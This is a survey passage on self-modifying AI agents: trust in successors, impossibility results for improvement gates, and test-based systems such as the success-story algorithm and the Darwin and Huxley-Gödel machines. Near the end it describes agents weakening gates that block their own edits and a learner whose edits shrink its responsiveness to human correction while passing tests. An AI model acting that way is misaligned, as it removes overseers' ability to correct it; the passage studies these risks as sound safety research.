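Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed one alternative, logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Such a reasoner comes to trust its own later probabilities in a certain average sense. This result is about beliefs, but an agent choosing a successor also needs to trust the successor's decisions.

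*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results about decisions. In the paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. The agents maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

In the simplest result from Demski and colleagues, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some fixed policy behaves the same way and has the same utility. Everitt and colleagues used much the same argument to show that rewrites are unnecessary. Demski and colleagues find their version unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust.

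An agent that chooses one action at a time while uncertain about its other choices can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red on this one too, and it would gain by modifying itself.

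Demski and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't prefer to modify itself if such coordination problems never occur, but they admit that their result depends mostly on this assumption. The assumption also leaves the trust unexplained, since it amounts to assuming that the agent considers its own decisions good. Their formalism treats every self-modification as certain to succeed.

### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

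Two papers from 2026 use the theory of computation to study what any self-modifying program could do, whether or not it relies on proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, a program that receives the current agent and a proposed replacement and must always stop with a yes or a no. They prove that if agents can be arbitrary programs, no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

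Their score is very simple. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent scores 0 and somebody claims to have a perfect gate. We can write a replacement that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

| The gate's verdict | The replacement's output | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
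| accept | 0 | accepts a program that is no better |
| reject | 1 | rejects an improvement |

The replacement can reconstruct its own code, as a Gödel machine can. The same trick defeats a search program that only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one.

Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. If it were right with probability at least two-thirds on every input, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of random choices and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the harmful replacement harder to write, but the replacement still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always stops with an answer.

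A gate can easily meet one of the two requirements by rejecting everything, since it then never accepts a bad replacement. A gate that requires a proof in a sound system is also safe, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that a replacement is better may require proving that the current program never stops, and no fixed proof system can prove every true statement of that kind. This limit applies even if the successor proves nothing itself, so it is separate from the Löbian obstacle.

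All these results assume that a program may run for any length of time before it receives its score. If each program has a time limit and the number of proposals is also limited, a gate can run every candidate and compare the results. The harmful replacement then fails because it has to run the gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

The method extends to an agent that interacts with its environment for a fixed number of steps. The agent must have finitely many actions and observations and limited computation per step. The gate must also be able to compute the environment's probabilities and rewards as exact fractions. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million observation sequences after 20 steps and about 10³⁰ after 100.

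Agents with limited lifetimes avoid the impossibility result only if someone else has time to evaluate them. A Gödel machine with a million steps left can't simulate even one successor's next million steps before it runs out of time. It could run a shorter trial, but Moser and colleagues show that repeated short trials can mislead it.

In an example from Moser and colleagues, an agent faces a set of tasks, and the trial counts only those it completes quickly. Suppose the first agent completes all ten tasks, but slowly. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to complete another. After five updates, the trial score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can complete has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate's assessment of the trial score was correct for every update. An occasional trial with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but they leave open how quickly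 such losses could build up if the program proposing the updates adapts to the schedule of longer trials.

### Which rewrites a program can reach

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask which programs a self-modifying program could turn into. Most of their paper concerns language models, but their theorems are about an idealised program that contains a description of itself. At each stage the program reconstructs its own code and simulates it for a limited number of steps. An evaluator judges the simulation, and a modifier produces a new program, which runs at the next stage.

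Their completeness theorem states that a program of this kind can reach any other program in finitely many stages. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every possible string of symbols, storing each in a spare part of the program. When the stored string is the code of the target program, a final rewrite installs it. The program can also replace the part that carries out its rewrites by storing the new version as data, transferring control to it, and then overwriting the old version.

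Taken literally, the theorem is too strong, because not every program of this kind can reach every other. In the definitions of Zhang and colleagues, a program's own evaluator and modifier determine its successor, so a program whose modifier always returns it unchanged will never become anything else. The proof supplies a different evaluator and modifier, so it shows only that a suitably chosen modifier can reach any part of the code.

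Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety rule written into a program's own code can't be unconditionally secure, and that a guarantee must come from outside the program, for instance from hardware it can't write to. This holds in the more limited sense that storing a rule in the program doesn't protect the rule. The program may still keep the rule indefinitely because its evaluator rejects any change to it, as a realistic agent keeps its goal. The rule's protection then depends on how well the evaluator works.

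Zhang and colleagues also show that if the evaluator checks proofs and the modifier searches for them, their design becomes a Gödel machine, making the same rewrites in the same order. That version faces the Löbian obstacle too. For their general design, they settle for approximate trust in the successor over a limited simulation.

The completeness theorem sets no limit on the number of stages. Going through all strings of up to 100 bits takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ stages, so a program with limited running time would reach very few targets by the method in the proof. A modifier that already contained the target's code could install it in one stage, but that code would first have to be found. The theorem does not determine which programs an agent could reach in the time it has, or which of those its evaluator would accept.

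## Rewrites accepted on tests or statistical evidence

In several formal models and a growing number of working systems, the agent tries a rewrite, keeps it if performance improves, and otherwise returns to the old version. Unlike the Gödel machine, it doesn't need to prove that a rewrite is beneficial before making it.

### Instructions that change the policy

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner whose policy is a table of probabilities. The learner has a row of program cells, and the table gives the probability of each instruction or number that a cell might contain. To act, the learner moves along the row, draws the contents of the cells at random using these probabilities, and carries out the result. Most instructions do arithmetic or copy numbers, but *IncProb*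 raises a single probability in the table by 15% and rescales the others for that cell. No probability may fall below 0.001.

*IncProb* is an action like any other, so the policy determines how often the learner changes its policy and which entries it changes. One change can make later changes more or less likely, and in that sense the learner can learn how to learn. The learner aims to collect reward faster during a single life of limited length, and its changes use up some of that time.

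Nothing in the table stops the learner from making itself worse. Preventing that is the job of the success-story algorithm, which runs at occasional checkpoints and is not part of the policy. Before each change, the learner saves the old probabilities. At a checkpoint, the algorithm takes the latest batch of changes and works out the average reward per step since that batch began. It compares this with the average since the previous surviving batch began, or since the start of the learner's life if there is none. If the newer average is not higher, the algorithm restores the saved probabilities and tests the next batch down. If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to time $t$ and $t_1<t_2<\ldots<t_V$ are the starting times of the surviving batches, the result is always

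$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1}<\cdots<\frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

### One checkpoint

Suppose the work-or-idle machine made one batch of changes after step 100 and another after step 300. It earned 10 in the first 100 steps, 40 in the next 200 and 30 in the last 200 before a checkpoint at step 500.

| Measured from | Steps | Reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 500 | 80 | 0.16 |
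| Step 100 | 400 | 70 | 0.175 |
| Step 300 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |

The average since step 300 is lower than the average since step 100, so the algorithm undoes the second batch. It then keeps the first batch because 0.175 is higher than 0.16. Reward per step after the second batch was still higher than the original policy's 0.1, but lower than with the first batch alone.

The first batch of changes gets credit for everything the machine earned after it, including under the second batch. This is deliberate, because an early change may be useful mainly for the later changes it makes possible. A Gödel machine must also take later rewrites into account, but it does so by reasoning about them in advance.

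Each batch gets only one trial, and the algorithm cannot separate its effect from that of other events. If the owner doubled the machine's reward at step 300, the machine would earn 60 instead of 30 over the last 200 steps. The three averages would be 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30, so the algorithm would keep both batches, even though the second still slows the machine down. A jammed conveyor could likewise make the algorithm undo a good change. Schmidhuber and his co-authors assume only that a change that has looked useful so far will stay useful until the next checkpoint, when it is tested again. They do not guarantee that the learner will find the best policy, or how fast it will improve.

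The policy also influences when checkpoints occur. In the version with *IncProb*, a checkpoint follows a set number of further rewards, so if a change stopped all reward, the checkpoint that would review it would be delayed. The minimum probability of 0.001 limits this risk because the learner may still happen to take a rewarded action. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, considers the flexible timing an advantage because the learner can learn to wait until its reward statistics are reliable.

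In one experiment the learner had to compute harder formulas as it improved, from $x+y$ up to $(x+y-z)^8$. It mastered the last one after about 100 million trials, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. In a maze experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues used the algorithm to supervise a different learning method, and the total search fell from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. At the end 63 changes were still in force, compared with 996 when changes were never undone.

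### The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a collection of coding agents that rewrite agent code, meaning the prompts, tools and workflow around a language model. The model itself stays frozen. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes the procedure from its public logs. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks a parent from it with probability proportional to

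$$\frac{\sigma\big(10(s-0.5)\big)}{1+c},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $s$ is the share of test tasks the agent solves and $c$ is the number of children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has any children and 0.1 after four. An agent that solves a fifth of them starts at about 0.05, so it can still become a parent.

Usually a reasoning model then reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the parent writes into the code to produce a child. The child attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and 50 more if it does well enough. The strongest agents attempt 200 in total. Over 80 rounds the best score rose from 0.20 to 0.50. It reached only 0.39 when the original agent did all the editing, and 0.23 when the system kept no archive and always edited the latest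 working agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues introduced later in 2025, picks parents by how well their descendants do on the tests instead of by their own scores, because an agent that writes good code may still produce poor successors. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran both machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, starting from an agent that solved 60.0%. The Darwin machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley machine 88.3%, a difference of one task, but the Huxley machine took less than half the time.

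Ren and colleagues also built ELITE, a system that evolves without running any candidate on a benchmark task. It modifies the same parent in several separate ways, and a language model reads the programs and combines the compatible parts into one successor. Automatic checks establish only that the successor runs and its basic functions work. ELITE reached 85.6%, nearly nine times faster than the Darwin machine, though performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the validity checks. Reading the code seems to have provided most of the information that the other two systems got from time-consuming tests.

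*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights. The agent found that when its replies began by restating what "the user" wanted, they tended to run past the length limit. The cut-off text then entered the next prompt and made another overlong reply more likely. The agent made such openings rarer with a small change to one layer and confirmed the benefit with a nightly run on 256 tasks. After the change, it used about 8% fewer tokens per episode.

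### What a test cannot replace

All these systems lack the guarantee of the Gödel machine's Global Optimality Theorem that switching now is better than continuing to search. A test score measures how one version did on one sample of tasks. It doesn't compare accepting the rewrite with waiting for a better one, and it gives little information about the rewrites the new version will make later. The Huxley machine obtains a little of this information by scoring a version's descendants.

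When an agent accepts rewrites on tests or statistical evidence, nobody has to write axioms, and the agent can adopt improvements that no one could prove. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber considers his proof-based design "theoretically much more powerful" than the success-story algorithm, but suggests that a self-modifying learner of that older kind could serve as a Gödel machine's initial program.

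### Do the agents aim their rewrites?

The Darwin machine's rise from 0.20 to 0.50 has two possible explanations. The system may diagnose failures and fix them, or it may make many changes of mixed quality and keep the lucky ones. Rong He found a way to test the first explanation. The machine draws the failed task at random from all the tasks the parent failed. If the failure guides the rewrite, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failures. For a rewrite prompted by failure $e$, out of the parent's failures $F$, the measure is

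$$d = Y(e)-\text{average of } Y(t) \text{ over the other tasks in } F$$

where $Y(t)$ is 1 if the child solves task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. If a parent failed eleven tasks and the child solves the one it was meant to learn from and two of the other ten, $d$ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Across six public runs, 145 rewrites qualified for the analysis. Twelve of them (8.3%) fixed the failure they targeted, while chance alone would have produced about 16. The rewritten agents solved 11.6% of the other failures, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test would have had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points.

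A typical rewrite in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. Rong He also simulated the run with rewrites that made no difference on average, keeping the measured spread in their effects and the machine's selection rules. The median best score in the simulation was 0.51, almost exactly what the real machine achieved. Selection among undirected changes could therefore account for the whole improvement, although the simulation can't show that it did. Self-editing did seem to make a working child more likely, with 49% of attempts producing one, compared with 33% when the original agent did the editing.

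A rewrite can be useful even when $d$ is near zero, since an excellent change that fixed every failure equally would have a $d$ of zero. Rewrites in the Darwin Gödel Machine are also meant to be general improvements, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task.

In a controlled experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own instructions after seeing one failed question and the correct answer. The rewrites fixed that question in 51.9% of cases and the other failures in 27.4%, so the feedback did direct them. But the model's overall score fell by 19 percentage points on average, and only 4 of 27 rewrites improved on the original. More than half of the newly wrong answers were marked wrong for their form, often because a rewrite had dropped or changed the line about length and format. In a second study, rewrites could not change that line, and the losses almost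 disappeared.

The rewrites raised the score by an average of 5.4 points when the instructions contained planted errors that each caused many failures, but the diagnoses were still unreliable. One planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In six of twelve cases, the diagnosis attributed the failures to the model not following this rule, and none of the twelve rewrites fixed the problem.

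The second study kept the target question the same and varied the failure given to the model. Qwen3-4B fixed the target 20 points more often when given that question than when given a different failure of the same type. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

### Five parts of a learner

Passing a test is weak evidence if the agent had enough freedom to fit the test. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* makes this precise for agents that learn to classify examples. It divides each agent into five parts that a rewrite could change.

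| Part | What it covers | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | how the learner adjusts to data | a new step size or stopping rule |
| Representational | which rules it can express | extra features |
| Architectural | how information flows through it | an added planning module |
| Substrate | the machine and memory it runs on | a move to a smaller memory |
| Metacognitive | which edits it considers and accepts | a different acceptance test |

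As the learner edits itself, it moves from one hypothesis class (the set of rules it can choose from) to another, and its utility function $u$ determines which edits it accepts. Its reachable family is every rule in every class it could arrive at this way:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}(u)=\bigcup_{H\ \text{reachable under}\ u} H$$

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible such a family is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the family's rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner sorts machine parts by size, and its rules all have the form "faulty if above the cutoff". These rules can label one part either way. With two parts of different sizes, no cutoff makes the smaller one faulty and the larger one good, so the dimension is 1. Rules that use the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ in the size have dimension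 $d+1$.

The learner is guaranteed to come close to the best available rule with high probability, given enough data from any source, if and only if the reachable family has finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, a large sample gives accurate error estimates for every rule in the family at once. If it is infinite, then for any sample size the family can match every labelling of some set of that many examples, so a perfect fit may give no information about the next example.

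Bounding the dimension of each class separately is not enough. For example, an agent that holds one rule at a time always has a class of dimension 0, but if its edits could lead it to any rule, the reachable family would have infinite dimension.

Finite dimension doesn't protect against every edit. A learner that moves to a memory with a fixed number of states can't store arbitrarily large cutoffs, so it can lose the ability to learn cutoffs on the whole numbers, even though their dimension is 1.

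### How a utility can reward the wrong edits

The agent in this theory edits itself only after proving that the edit immediately raises its utility. A Gödel machine also needs a proof before it edits itself, but this agent's utility depends on the evidence already collected, so its proof establishes nothing about future data.

Suppose the learner has measured 20 parts and uses polynomials. Its utility is 0.9 times its accuracy on those parts, plus a bonus of 0.1 × (1 − 1/*k*), where *k* is the VC dimension. A designer might add such a bonus to encourage versatility. With degree 1, the learner gets 18 of the 20 right, for a utility of 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. Degree 2 includes all the degree 1 rules, so the learner does at least as well on the data, and the larger bonus raises its utility to at least about 0.877. The learner can prove that its utility would increase, so it rewrites itself to use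 degree 2.

The same argument applies to every later increase. By degree 19, the learner can match any labels for the 20 parts, including wrong ones, and the bonus keeps rising after that. Each edit is an improvement by the agent's own standard, but the reachable family has infinite dimension.

This proof depends mostly on the bonus. Without it, our learner would gain nothing by going past degree 19 on the same 20 parts, although new data could lead it to start raising the degree again. A learner that loses the guarantee can still learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* acknowledges that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts.

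As a remedy, the paper proposes that the agent accept an edit only if it meets two conditions. The new class must stay inside a family fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most $K$, and the error on separate validation data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and $\tau$ is the improvement the designer wants.

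With $\varepsilon$ = 0.02 and $\tau$ = 0.01, the measured error has to fall by 0.05, for example from 0.30 to 0.25. The true error was then at least 0.28 before the edit and is at most 0.27 after it, so it fell by at least 0.01. An agent whose true error could fall by at most 0.2 in total can therefore make no more than 20 such edits. Measuring the error this precisely with 95% confidence takes about 32,500 validation examples for $K$ = 10, up to a constant factor.

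The guarantee holds only while the gates remain intact. An agent that can edit its metacognitive part may have a reason to weaken a gate that blocks edits it would otherwise make. The designer can make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside the agent, or require every edit to the gates to preserve the same limit. The paper does not claim to solve the problem of how to protect the last gate.

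A validation test can also miss changes it doesn't measure. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that responds to task reward and human correction, and whose edits gradually shrink the weight on correction towards zero. Its task performance can keep improving, so it could pass both gates. One proposed safeguard is to check how much a batch of corrections still changes the learner.

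### A guarantee for agents with a frozen model

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, apply a similar pair of gates to systems like the Darwin machine. At step $k$ the agent is

$$A_k=(M,\ C_k)$$

where $M$ is the frozen language model and $C_k$ is the harness, which consists of the prompts, code, tools and the logic that coordinates them. The agent faces two kinds of task. User tasks come from the people it serves. A self-modification task gives it material about its failures, and it has to return an edit to its harness. The same agent does both, so an accepted edit also changes how it writes later edits. Its score counts only user tasks.

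The worry is that an edit fixes some tasks and breaks others. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the edit's contribution to the overall score through failed tasks, and $D$ the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks the agent already handled. Then

$$\text{overall gain}\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,D$$

Suppose the agent fails 30% of its tasks and an edit raises the expected score on those by 0.2, so $L$ is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If its scores on the other tasks change by 0.05 on average, then in the worst case all of those changes are losses and lower the overall score by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The overall gain is still at least 0.06 − 0.035 = 0.025.

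In practice, the agent must estimate these quantities from samples. The validation rule sets a minimum for $L$ and a maximum for $D$, and subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the guaranteed gain. It accepts the edit only if the remainder, $\Delta_k$, is positive. The probability that the agent adopts an edit with a true gain below $\Delta_k$ is then at most a small number that depends on the sample sizes.

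These probabilities add up over several steps, so with ten steps at 0.5% each, there is at least a 95% chance that the total gain is no smaller than the sum of the accepted $\Delta_k$. Small errors therefore don't compound as they do for the imperfect planners of Tětek and colleagues. The guarantee assumes that user tasks keep coming from the same distribution, and the agent needs fresh reference data after every accepted edit.

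The rule stops accepting edits when the agent's score is near the maximum. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks, the rule allows an average change of 0.05 on the rest, and sampling errors total 0.01. The rule then can't accept any edit once the agent's score reaches about 0.94, even a harmless improvement. Measuring an edit's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest allowed loss, makes it possible to accept edits above that score. But this takes more test runs as the score approaches the maximum, and in the worst case the minimum number grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

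Cai and colleagues tried their approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three procedures made 288 attempts at an edit. About a third of the results appeared to meet the target in repeated tests, but only two passed validation, so the strict rule that protects the agent from bad edits also turned down most of the apparently good ones. One rejected edit had an estimated $L$ of 0.146, but with only 48 validation tasks, its lower confidence limit was 0.038, below the target of 0.05. Later runs supported a real gain of at least 0.055 on the test set.

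### Trials instead of foresight

An agent that names its successor changes completely and instantly, uses no resources to do so, and knows exactly what it will get. The systems in this section change one probability, one layer or one tool at a time. Many of their edits produce a program that doesn't work, and finding out requires test runs that use resources. These are ordinary features of real self-modification, but most of the older models don't include them.

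But few of these agents predict what a successor will do before they create it. A realistic agent rejects a bad successor because it foresees the result, whereas the Darwin machine has to build the successor and run it. Testing successors this way is reasonable if a failed trial does no harm and the fault appears quickly. A 30-day trial would give a perfect score to a machine that works for 66 days and then idles forever, because the fault appears only after the trial ends.

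Faults in an agent's ability to improve itself are even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the agent accepts a genuine improvement and can then no longer produce an acceptable edit. Tests on user tasks would not reveal this. A Gödel machine would have to account for the loss when proving its target theorem, and the Huxley machine might detect it after a few generations of poor descendants.

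The goal usually stays fixed because the benchmark or reward lies outside the code that the agent edits, so the agent cannot switch to an easier goal. Ren and colleagues mention an exception, RQGM, which changes its evaluation criteria during the search.

A fixed goal can still be slightly wrong, and that error can easily outweigh a small verified gain. Cai and colleagues show that if the reward can differ from what the designer wants by up to 0.02 on any outcome, a verified gain of 0.025 guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.015.
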